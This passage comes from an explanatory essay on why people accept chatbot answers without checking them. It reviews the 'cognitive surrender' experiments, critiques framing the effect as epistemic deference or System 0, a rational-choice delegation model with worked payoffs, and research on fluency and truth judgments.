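However, people consulted the chatbot no more often under time pressure (49.9 percent of questions) than without it (53.9 percent). They also followed faulty advice about equally often, 72.3 percent of the time under pressure and 74.6 percent without it. Among the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under pressure still answered 71.3 percent of questions correctly when it was accurate, more than twice the unaided figure, but only 12.1 percent when it was faulty. The 170 who used it once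 or never performed much like people without a chatbot.

The pooled analysis of all three studies finds that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. But most of that change came from people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and then failed to find the right one. This group grew by about 8 points while correct overrides fell by about 12, which leaves only about 4 points for any growth in surrender. The deadline mainly made it harder for people who distrusted the model to find the right answer.

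Study 3 tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful, using 450 online participants. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and was told after each question whether its answer was correct. This raised the rate at which participants overrode faulty advice from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often (92.2 percent against 87.6), so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious of all advice.

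| Percent correct | Unaided | Chatbot accurate | Chatbot faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The paid group did better in every column, but a faulty chatbot also lowered their accuracy more, by 18.7 points from their unaided score, compared with 11.7 points for the unpaid group. Their accuracy could fall further because more of them would have found the right answer alone. These differences are rough because each person answered only one question unaided.

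Study 3 also measured people's confidence in each answer. It averaged 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without. People were still more often right when they felt surer, but their confidence was no lower when the chatbot was wrong, so it was no guide to the chatbot's errors.

The three studies add up to 1,294 people, while the abstract gives 1,372. An extra online sample of 81, which Shaw and Nave ran as a check on Study 1 and included only in the pooled analysis, explains most of the difference. It brings the total to 1,375, and the remaining gap of three is too small to affect any result. The methods section for Study 3 also contains a slip. It lists 238 people in the paid group and 212 in the unpaid one, but the standard errors and the number of unaided answers fit the reverse.

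In the pooled analysis, the odds of a right answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was accurate than when it was faulty. Odds ratios sound more dramatic than the percentages behind them. In Study 3, for instance, people got 74.4 percent right with accurate advice and 37.7 percent with faulty advice.

### Who resisted

After the questions, participants rated their trust in AI and their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking), and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). In the pooled data, one standard deviation more trust multiplied the odds of surrendering to a wrong answer, rather than overriding it correctly, by 4.36. One standard deviation more need for cognition cut those odds by about half, and the same increase in fluid intelligence cut them by nearly two-thirds.

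These traits seem to matter at different points. In Study 2, frequent users of the chatbot trusted AI more and enjoyed thinking slightly less than people who did not use it, but the two groups scored the same on intelligence. Intelligence apparently did little to stop people from asking the chatbot, but at least in Study 1 it helped them reject a bad answer, probably in part because they could work out the right one. Need for cognition did not reliably predict whether people followed the chatbot in either of the first two studies, and its effect is clear only in the pooled data.

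Another study gives some support to the result for need for cognition. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an adviser who argued for a predetermined answer, and those with a high need for cognition resisted best. The result for trust is harder to interpret because Shaw and Nave measured trust after people had used the chatbot. Someone who followed it happily may have reported more trust as a result.

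### Did anyone see surrender happen?

Surrender happens in the mind, but Shaw and Nave measure it by the answer a person gives. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they count repeating its answer as surrender and giving the right answer as offloading. By this measure, 73.2 percent of cases were surrender and 19.7 percent were offloading. In the other 7.1 percent, people gave a different wrong answer.

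The scoring doesn't match the definitions. It counts a person who checked the chatbot's reasoning carefully but missed the flaw as having surrendered. It also counts a person who ignored the reply and worked out the answer alone as having offloaded, though they delegated nothing. When the chatbot was accurate, checking and copying both lead to the same answer, so the scoring can't distinguish between them.

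The experiments also did not record what people thought before they consulted the chatbot. This matters especially here because the faulty chatbot gave the answer that the questions tempt people to give anyway. Someone who had already settled on ten cents before seeing the chatbot give that answer did not hand over their judgment to it.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. In Study 1, faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions. If all of that harm came from the 52.8 percent of questions on which people consulted the chatbot, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points. People followed the faulty chatbot in about 80 of every 100 consultations. On balance, they would otherwise have been right in about 27 of those 80, and would probably have made a mistake without it in the other 53 or so. The estimate assumes that people who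 consulted the chatbot were about as good at the questions as those who didn't.

Losing 27 right answers in every 100 consultations is a large effect, and the people who would have erred anyway didn't check either. But Frederick's test was already measuring this failure to engage System 2 before chatbots existed.

These questions are so easy to check that a person who did so would usually have found the error, so copied wrong answers are decent evidence that people didn't check. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of the definition, that people gave up control and took the model's judgment for their own. Testing that would require some record of how people reached their answers, such as what they wrote down, how long they spent on the chatbot's explanation, or whose answer they felt it was.

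Other researchers have already extended the inference. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, calls a pattern in study time and retained knowledge the "behavioral signature" of surrender across a population. Such a pattern is further removed from the individual decision to accept or check an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which also draws on the idea of surrender, more cautiously recommends measuring verification directly.

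### An old habit under a new name

The main published critique, *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026), accepts the experimental findings but argues that surrender is what philosophers call epistemic deference, or accepting a claim because of who made it. Patients do this when they accept a diagnosis without following the doctor's reasoning. The critics expect that the results would "in all likelihood replicate" with a confident human adviser in place of the chatbot. If so, a simple heuristic, "this source usually knows", would explain the findings without a third system.

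Two months before the critique appeared, the host of The Capitol Forum's call had asked Shaw and Nave whether people surrender to human experts too. They answered that a chatbot is available at any hour, never gets tired and covers almost any subject, while a doctor or lawyer has one specialty and takes effort to reach. That is a good explanation of why people ask a chatbot more often, but it doesn't explain why they accept the answer, which is what surrender means. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that if AI differs from a human adviser only in scale, speed or availability, the difference is one of degree rather than kind. Differences of degree can matter enormously in practice, as the difference between walking and driving does, but explaining them doesn't require a new part of the mind.

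Shaw and Nave's other answer comes from Study 3. They argue that if people follow AI because they think it is usually right, showing them its errors should make them follow it less. The rate of following faulty advice did fall, from 80.0 to 57.7 percent, and they treat the following that remained as evidence of surrender.

This does not separate the two explanations. A heuristic based on past accuracy should weaken as errors accumulate, but each person answered only seven questions, one of them unaided, and could expect only about three wrong answers from the chatbot. The 57.7 percent includes cases from before a person had learned of any error. The chatbot was also right half the time, about as often as many of these people were alone, so even someone who had learned its exact accuracy had no strong reason to stop following its advice. And because pay and feedback were introduced together,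 the study can't show whether people changed because they had learned something about the chatbot or because they were trying harder. It would be more informative to compare how often people overrode the chatbot before and after they first noticed it make an error.

Jones and colleagues come closer to testing the critics' prediction. Their study fills some gaps in the Wharton experiments, though it isn't a replication. In four preregistered experiments, people answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, discussed five of them with an adviser, and then answered those five again, so their answers from before the discussion were on record. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5, released in 2025, or another participant, and nobody was told which.

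In the first conversation, people who disagreed with their adviser switched to its answer 83 percent of the time if it was GPT-5 and 50 percent of the time if it was a person. Shaw and Nave can cite that 33-point difference, while their critics can cite how often people gave way to an anonymous stranger on questions where they had felt nearly 90 percent sure. But unlike the confident doctor in the critics' example, the human advisers were members of the public with no special knowledge. They had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned them, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's.

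The difference seems to have come more from what the model wrote than from its being a model. About half of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to an AI, and this made no significant difference to how often they were persuaded. In another experiment, some people talked with a model, while others saw only a line stating the LLM assistant's answer. The model argued against correct answers that people held with 95 percent confidence on average, and it persuaded them in 42 percent of conversations. The line alone persuaded them in only 17 percent of cases, though it should have worked nearly as well if people simply handed their judgment to AI. They apparently went wrong because they read the arguments and found them convincing, rather than because they didn't read them.

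That experiment also tested whether people adjust to an adviser's record. When people received feedback, accurate earlier advice made both the conversations and the bare lines more persuasive, by about the same amount on the main measure. Jones and colleagues call this consistent with a "deflationary" account, in which people learn how well the adviser's answer predicts the correct one, as they would with any other clue. In the experiment with GPT-5, when the model was right half the time and people received feedback, its success in disagreements fell from 74 percent in the first conversation to 55 percent in the fifth. We would expect that kind of decline if people were relying less and less on a heuristic.

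One result from Jones and colleagues suggests something more like surrender. In the experiment without feedback, people rated an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as more likely to say incorrect things (4.0 out of 7) than one that had been right four times (3.0). Yet in the last conversation they switched to the first adviser's answer almost as often as to the second's (89 percent of the time against 90). They seem to have noticed a problem with the adviser and followed its advice anyway. The researchers offer this as one reading. Another is that people inferred the adviser's reliability afterward from how often they had agreed with it.

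On this evidence, the heuristic is the better explanation. It accounts for the high rate of acceptance, the influence of trust and the partial effect of feedback, and it fits within System 1. Tri-System Theory is still useful for describing the ways a person can reach an answer when a model is available. Its experiments measured the harm from bad answers well, but they didn't show that the mind works differently when the source is a machine.

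### A filter in front of intuition

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also object that Tri-System Theory puts System 3 in the wrong place. The theory mostly concerns a person who has a problem and may consult a chatbot about it. But AI often acts before anyone consults it, by ranking search results, choosing what appears in a feed or suggesting the next words of an email. Massimo Chiriatti, one of the coauthors, had earlier proposed the name System 0 for this layer because it shapes the material that Systems 1 and 2 work on.

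Their example is the AI summary at the top of a Google search. Suppose someone searches for a medicine's side effects and the summary lists four. The person may think carefully about all four, but won't consider a fifth that the summary omitted. They are fully using System 2, but only on a list that a machine has already shortened. The usual measure of over-reliance would not detect this, since the person was never offered a wrong answer to accept or reject.

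The critics also claim that System 0 becomes part of the user. They draw on the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that a notebook can count as part of the mind of a man with a failing memory if he always carries and trusts it. They argue that navigation apps are becoming part of the mind in the same way, because drivers treat the suggested route as simply the way to go. They therefore object to Shaw and Nave's account on the grounds that people can surrender only to something outside themselves, so a machine to which they surrender can't be one of the mind's own systems. This is a fair objection to the name "System 3", but it does little to weaken the theory, which already places System 3 outside the brain.

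It also raises a problem for the critics, because if AI is part of the user's mind, it is unclear how it can threaten the user. They reply that AI can be fully integrated and still serve aims the user never chose, such as a company's wish to keep people engaged. They call this "cognitive colonization" and reserve the term for cases in which the system has become part of how a person thinks, outsiders have set its aims, and the person can't see those aims at work and would reject them on reflection. They describe it as a theoretical construct rather than something researchers have already isolated.

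The contrast between the theories is less sharp than the critics suggest. Shaw and Nave's diagram allows a question to reach the machine before the person has thought about it, and they cite Chiriatti's work when they describe that route. But the experiments tested only consultation. Participants read each question first and didn't use the chatbot nearly half the time, so the results aren't evidence about a filter that people can't decline.

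Most of the evidence for System 0 comes from studies that other researchers designed for other purposes. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues rely particularly on an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI and kept repeating its bias after the help stopped. The critics argue that surrender should end with the consultation, so the bias must have become part of how these people thought. But ordinary learning would produce the same result without an extended mind. A student whose teacher explains something wrongly will repeat the mistake after the lesson.

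A more informative study would directly compare two groups given the same wrong answer. One group would see it above the question without asking, and the other would have to request it. If System 0 is a distinct influence, the unrequested answer should sway people more than the requested one, and fewer of the people who saw it unasked should remember afterward that it came from a machine.

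## The rational-choice view of delegating without checking

On the dual-process account, a person who copies a chatbot's answer has skipped thinking they ought to have done. An economist would first ask how much time and effort that thinking would have taken. Suppose a cook asks a chatbot to convert cups of flour into grams, and it gets 95 of 100 such questions right. Looking up the answer elsewhere takes two minutes and always gives the right figure, while a wrong answer wastes half an hour of baking. Over 100 questions, checking every answer takes 200 minutes and prevents 150 minutes of wasted baking, so the cook saves 50 minutes by never checking, even after accepting five wrong answers.

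In general, a check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check

For the cook, the left side is 0.05 × 1 × 30 = 1.5 minutes and the right side is 2 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. For a parent asking about the dose of a medicine, an error could be so harmful that checking is worthwhile even if the chatbot is right 999 times in 1,000. As a chatbot gets more reliable, fewer of its answers are worth checking, so people who follow the rule may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

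### The price of thinking

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, a person picks the action with the best expected outcome, and working out which action that is costs nothing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, subtract the cost of thinking. They call a heuristic resource-rational if, of all the heuristics a person's brain can carry out, it has the highest value of

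E[u(result)] − E[cost]

Here u(result) is how good the outcome is, cost is the value of the time and attention the heuristic uses, and E is the average over possible outcomes. A rule that gives slightly worse answers can still be the best one if it frees enough time for other decisions.

People don't have to make this calculation every time, which would defeat the purpose because deciding how much to think also takes thought. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and mental development have already solved the problem for most decisions, so people can usually rely on a simple rule. Chatbots are too new for evolution to have shaped how people use them, which leaves learning, and learning needs feedback. A cook who gets a wrong conversion finds out when the cake fails, but someone who asks about the history of their street may never find out that the answer was wrong. Lieder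 and Griffiths allow for limited experience by also defining the best heuristic relative to what a person has been able to learn. By that definition, never checking can be rational for someone who hasn't noticed any errors, even if some of the answers were wrong.

Resource rationality doesn't imply that people always think too little. Lieder and Griffiths cite research in which people making simple visual judgments, such as which way a field of dots is moving, gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

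The rational-choice view was proposed as a method for building models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging people. When a model's predictions fail, researchers revise its assumptions about people's goals or mental effort and try again. That makes sense for building models, but it is a weak defense of unchecked answers, because one can always assume afterward that checking would have taken more effort than it was worth. To test the view, researchers have to change how much effort checking takes and see whether people's behavior changes too.

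### Mazes and bonuses

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran such tests in five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. Its suggestions were right 80 percent of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw an explanation, usually the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this route ran through a wall.

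Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium-sized mazes than on small ones, which take less work to check. Highlighting the route made no difference on the small mazes, since people could easily solve those themselves. It did reduce over-reliance on the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, where following a marked route takes much less work than finding one. The researchers had predicted a reduction on the medium mazes too, but didn't find it. Written directions, which people had to trace step by step, worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. People then accepted no wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw this version.

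In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes, earning a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a "strategic choice" and not an inevitable feature of the mind. The bonus result is their best evidence, because money doesn't make an error more visible and so probably changed how hard people looked. A blue line through a wall, by contrast, may catch the eye of someone who never decided to check. The bonus result also helps address a limitation of Shaw and Nave's third study, which introduced pay and feedback together and so could not separate their effects. In the maze experiment, people had practiced with feedback but received none while earning bonuses, so the larger bonus had its effect without feedback on new errors.

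Mazes are unusually easy to check, though, because anyone can recognize a wall. Recognizing an error in a contract takes legal knowledge, and the person may have asked the chatbot because they lacked it.

### When more thought makes the answer worse

The cook would gain from checking if it took no time or effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that in some situations extra information and thought make people less accurate, regardless of the time and effort involved. One of their examples is take-the-best, a heuristic people can use to guess which of two cities has more inhabitants. They go through a list of clues, starting with the one that has most often pointed to the right answer, and stop at the first clue that is true of only one city, such as having a team in the top soccer league. They ignore the remaining clues.

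Across 20 sets of real data, take-the-best predicted more accurately than multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. It looked up 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression fitted the data used to build it more closely, but some of the patterns it fitted were accidental and didn't recur in new cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton ask which environments suit which rule, a question they call ecological rationality, and don't conclude that simple rules are always better.

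"The chatbot probably knows" is also a rule that relies on a single clue. It works well when the chatbot is more accurate than the person and the person's doubts don't help identify its errors. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the person who accepted every answer scored 80, while the one who tossed a coin at each disagreement scored 70. Acting on such doubts lowers accuracy even when it takes no effort. The mazes differed because a nearly effortless way of spotting errors eliminated over-reliance.

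Take-the-best ranks clues by how often each has been right, which requires knowing the correct answers to past questions. Chatbot users often don't have those answers. A chatbot also answers questions on many subjects, and a record of good answers about flour is weak evidence that it will be right about tax law.

### Otto's notebook

People rarely check their own memories before acting on them, and Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis suggests that a tool should sometimes be treated the same way. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells their thought experiment about Otto, who relies on a notebook, and Inga, whose memory is sound. Both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the address, and Otto looks it up. Clark and Chalmers think that both believed the museum was on 53rd Street before they retrieved the address, because the notebook does for Otto what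 memory does for Inga.

Clark applies this view to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On his view, a person who thinks with a chatbot is doing what people have long done with pen and paper. Someone who accepts this can defend unchecked reliance by pointing out that nobody calls Inga lazy for trusting her memory.

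The comparison shows that using a tool without checking it isn't a failing in itself, but not that a chatbot deserves the same trust as a notebook. *Enacting Media* gives reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility as examples of the conditions a device must meet to count as part of the mind. A chatbot is accessible, but the user still needs to know whether it is reliable on the question at hand. A chatbot also composes something new, whereas Otto's notebook returns what he wrote in it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, therefore seem right to give generative AI its own category. They coin the word "midtended" for a process between creation a person steers from within and thinking that extends into outside tools.

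### Who saves the effort and who pays for the error

The cook saves the time and also has to eat the cake. At work, an employee saves the effort of checking, but much of the cost of an error falls on the employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe this situation mathematically. A worker has a task that can succeed or fail, and chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. The delegation rate d is the probability of handing the task to the AI. The checking effort s is how hard the worker looks for errors after delegating. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The probability of success is

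p = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

where p_w is the worker's own success rate and p_a is the AI's. The first term covers tasks that the worker does successfully by hand, and the second covers tasks that the AI gets right. The last term covers tasks that the AI gets wrong but the worker rescues, by catching the error, with probability φ(s), and then redoing the task correctly. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before.

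In Huang and colleagues' main illustration, a worker who puts effort s into checking catches a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, where α is the worker's skill at checking. At an effort of 0.5, a worker with a skill of 0.1 catches 9 percent of the errors, and one with a skill of 2 catches 67 percent.

Doing a task by hand or redoing it costs the worker 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency. Checking the AI's answer costs s, and using the AI costs nothing. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also bears 30 percent of the cost of the worker's effort, for instance through pay. The worker gets 75 percent of tasks right, and the AI gets 65 percent right.

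A worker with an efficiency of 0.5 pays 2.5 to do the task by hand. Without the AI, the task is worth

worker: 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0

employer: 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75

If the worker delegates the task and checks nothing, it is worth

worker: 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1

employer: 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the worker's skill. Success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure, so catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 after subtracting the cost of redoing the task. The AI errs 35 percent of the time, so catching every error would be worth 2.8 per task. For a worker with a skill of 0.1, the first bit of checking returns only 0.56 for every 1 it costs, so they don't check. For a worker with a skill of 2, it returns 11.2, so they keep checking until a little more effort returns no more than it costs, at an effort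 of 0.59.

| Worker with efficiency 0.5 | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Success rate | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | none | none | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates, skill 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates, skill 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Delegates, skill 2 | 0.59 | 70% | 83% | 4.5 | 9.3 |

The last row uses the same formulas as the others but goes beyond the plot by Huang and colleagues, which only covers skills up to 1. The most skilled worker in the table spends less effort than the worker in the row above and still catches more errors.

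The weak checker knows how often the AI is right, how often they are right themselves, and how bad they are at spotting its errors. They choose what is best for them given those facts, without bias or carelessness. Delegating lowers the success rate by 10 points, so the worker loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 but saves 2.5 in effort. The employer loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6 and gains only 0.75 from the saved effort. Even the least efficient worker in this example would save the employer only 1.5, so the employer always loses when a worker delegates without checking. Whether the worker over-relies on the AI therefore depends on whether one counts the worker's payoff or the employer's.

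### A small difference and a large jump

Two workers who are almost the same can behave very differently in this model. For a given checking effort, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d:

worker's payoff = f(s)·d + g

Here g is the payoff from working by hand and f(s) is what the worker gains or loses by delegating. If delegating 10 percent of tasks is worthwhile, delegating all of them is worth ten times as much, so the worker does best by delegating either all tasks or none.

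A weak checker who doesn't check will delegate if doing the task by hand costs more than 1.4, which corresponds to an efficiency below 0.72. At a cost of 1.39, the worker does everything by hand, succeeds 75 percent of the time and is worth about 7.1 to the employer. At 1.41, the worker delegates everything, the success rate falls to 65 percent and the value to the employer falls to 4.9.

Because of these jumps, an apparent improvement can leave the employer worse off. Among workers with an efficiency of 0.8, those with a checking skill just below 0.35 work by hand and are worth 7.2 to the employer. Those just above 0.35 delegate everything and check with an effort of 0.75, but they miss so many errors that their value falls to 7.0. The employer gains from delegation only once a worker's skill passes 0.39. A more accurate AI can cause a larger loss. If its success rate rises from 65 to 70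 percent, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a checking skill of 0.1 switches from working by hand to delegating without checking. The worker's payoff rises from 3.5 to 3.8, but their value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

At an efficiency of 0.5, workers delegate at every skill level, and checking rises gradually from zero once skill passes 0.18. The all-or-nothing choice also depends on the model being linear. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows with the square of the delegation rate, some workers delegated only part of their work, and delegation changed gradually instead of jumping. Some workers still delegated at the employer's expense.

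### What the worker has to know

The worker in these examples knows exactly how accurate the AI is, which few real users do. Huang and colleagues therefore add a version in which the worker acts on a mistaken belief about its accuracy. Suppose a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a skill of 0.1 thinks the AI is right 70 percent of the time, when it is actually right 65 percent of the time. They delegate without checking, expecting a payoff of 3.8. They get 3.1, less than the 3.5 they would have earned by hand, and their value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 4.9. This is over-reliance by either party's standard, since both are worse off.

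Excessive distrust of the AI can help the employer. Suppose a worker with an efficiency of 0.6 and the same poor checking skill thinks the AI is right only 60 percent of the time. The worker does the task by hand for a payoff of 2.5, though delegating would have given them 3.1. The employer gets 6.9 instead of 4.9. Across the range of workers, Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI makes harmful delegation more common, while underestimating it reduces both the harm and the benefits.

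Beliefs about the AI don't fully explain over-reliance, however. Skitka's students underestimated their automated aid and still followed most of its wrong directives, although they could have checked the gauges. A defender of the rational account could answer that checking them took attention away from following the target with the joystick. That may be true, but we would have to measure how much attention it took to know whether that justified not checking.

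Workers also have to know how good they are at checking, and Huang and colleagues' version with mistaken beliefs doesn't cover misjgments of that skill. Their formulas can still be used to calculate the effect of such a misjudgment. Suppose a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 believes their skill is 1 when it is 0.1. They check with an effort of 0.68 and expect to catch 58 percent of the AI's errors, but catch 12 percent. Their tasks succeed 68 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. Their payoff is 2.8, less than the 3.1 they would have had without checking, and the employer gets 5.5, still well below the 6.75 from work done by hand. The worker may not notice, because an error they miss looks like a right answer.

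The formula for p also assumes that people who check the AI never overrule it when it is right. This assumption matters in the one case where Huang and colleagues apply their formulas to real data, from a clinician reading chest X-rays. Over 38 cases, the clinician was fully right 44.7 percent of the time alone and 39.5 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 36.8 percent of the time. The researchers infer that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors and would do better to work alone. But before the calculation, they removed cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI. The clinician also took longer with the AI than without it, and the AI seems to save effort only after the researchers subtract the estimated time spent using the interface. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a validation of the model.

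Evidence on time pressure gives the rational account mixed support. When Huang and colleagues limit the worker's time or attention, some workers who would otherwise work by hand delegate without checking. But under Shaw and Nave's 30-second deadline, people consulted the chatbot no more often than they did without one, and followed its faulty advice about as often. The account can partly explain this result, because typing a question used up some of the 30 seconds. The evidence on pay fits the account better, since pay made people more careful in the mazes and, together with feedback, in Shaw and Nave's third study.

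Finally, the model covers a single task and treats checking skill as fixed. If delegating gradually weakened that skill, which experiments on unaided performance would have to test, a worker could end up delegating blindly even though every choice was rational by the model's standard. At an efficiency of 0.5, a worker with a skill of 0.2 still does a little checking. If months of delegating lowered the skill to 0.15, checking would no longer be worthwhile, and the worker would stop. A worker who weighs only the task at hand has no reason to consider that loss of skill when deciding whether to delegate.

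## The view that fluent wording is taken for knowledge

On the rational-choice account, people decide whether to check an answer partly by estimating how likely it is to be wrong. Few users know a chatbot's error rate, so according to the fluency account, they base the estimate on the wording. Clear, assured, well-organized prose sounds like the work of someone who knows the subject, so readers feel less need to check it.

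With human authors, this is a sensible heuristic. It usually takes some knowledge of inheritance tax to write a clear page about it, and people without that knowledge tend to be vague or misuse the terms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the value of the clue:

odds of being right after seeing polish = odds before × (share of right answers with polish ÷ share of wrong answers with polish)

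Suppose that 80 percent of the right answers people write about tax are well worded, but only 20 percent of the wrong ones are. Good wording is then four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so a reader who starts at even odds should end up 80 percent sure that a well-worded answer is right. A language model words almost all its answers well, whether or not they are right, so good wording should barely change the reader's confidence in them.

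Suppose a model gets 80 percent of tax questions right, which is odds of 4 to 1. A reader who knows this but still gives polished wording its old weight multiplies those odds by four and arrives at 16 to 1, or 94 percent confidence. That can be enough to prevent a check. If an error would waste 50 minutes and a reliable check takes five, checking is worthwhile at a 20 percent chance of error, because it saves 10 minutes on average. At 6 percent, it seems to save only three minutes, less than the check takes. Polish also doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong, since the wrong ones are polished too.

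### Easy to read, easy to believe

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy it feels to take in information. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so a paragraph that an accountant reads easily can be hard for other readers. The best-known evidence that it affects belief is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth.

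Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement that is easier to see, even when it isn't repeated. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the easy-to-see statements true more often. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for repetition in a later meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues.

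*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the small effect of color contrast on belief looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

An effect of wording, which is closer to what a chatbot provides, did not clearly replicate either. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people believed concrete trivia statements more than abstract ones. They were more likely to believe, for example, that Dickens "wrote" a certain play than that the play "is by" Dickens, though both were false. The effect was 0.48 standard deviations in a sample of 46 people. In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated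 the experiment with 246 people in classrooms and 220 online. They found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

The repetition effect is more robust but not universal. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, reanalyzed eight data sets covering 1,105 people. The great majority believed repeated statements more, but in five of the data sets a minority reliably believed them less.

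People may have learned to treat statements that are easy to process as true because ease and truth usually go together. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained people on statements where the easy ones tended to be false, and afterward they believed easy statements less. The effect of training with color contrast also carried over to repeated statements. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2016), Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello found that people unlearned the link less readily when the training used repetition instead of color. If the link is learned, chatbot users could also unlearn it, but only if they find out which fluent answers were wrong.

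Aktepe and Heck also tested the idea that ease matters only when it is unexpected, as when a clear statement follows several faint ones. They found no support for it. If it were true, it would weaken the fluency account, because nearly all of a chatbot's answers read smoothly and the surprise should soon wear off.

### Indifference to truth

Philosophers have approached the same worry by examining the model itself. Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who must pay attention to the truth to hide it, a bullshitter only wants to make an impression. Those who apply the term to language models argue that it fits whether or not a model has intentions. A model without intentions does not intend to tell the truth, and anything like an intention that a model does have comes from training it to produce text that resembles human writing,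 accurate or not. On this view, "hallucination" is a misleading word for a model's errors because it suggests that the model has misperceived the world, when it generates true and false sentences in the same way.

Defenders of the thesis distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The soft version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether a model can attempt anything. But neither version explains why readers believe the output, and Sariyar objected that the thesis doesn't explain why they find it useful. A source can also be indifferent to truth and still be accurate, as a thermometer is, and people are right to trust a thermometer with a good record.

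Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation", so that people feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine gives the user several documents to compare, while a chatbot merges its material into one finished answer. They point out that fluency and confidence tend to go with competence in ordinary conversation, so relying on them there is usually reasonable.

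They also hold that epistemia persists when every answer is correct, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. This makes epistemia much broader than over-reliance. By that standard, a traveler who trusts a train timetable has also skipped the evaluation, but people don't see this as a problem because the railway has checked the times.

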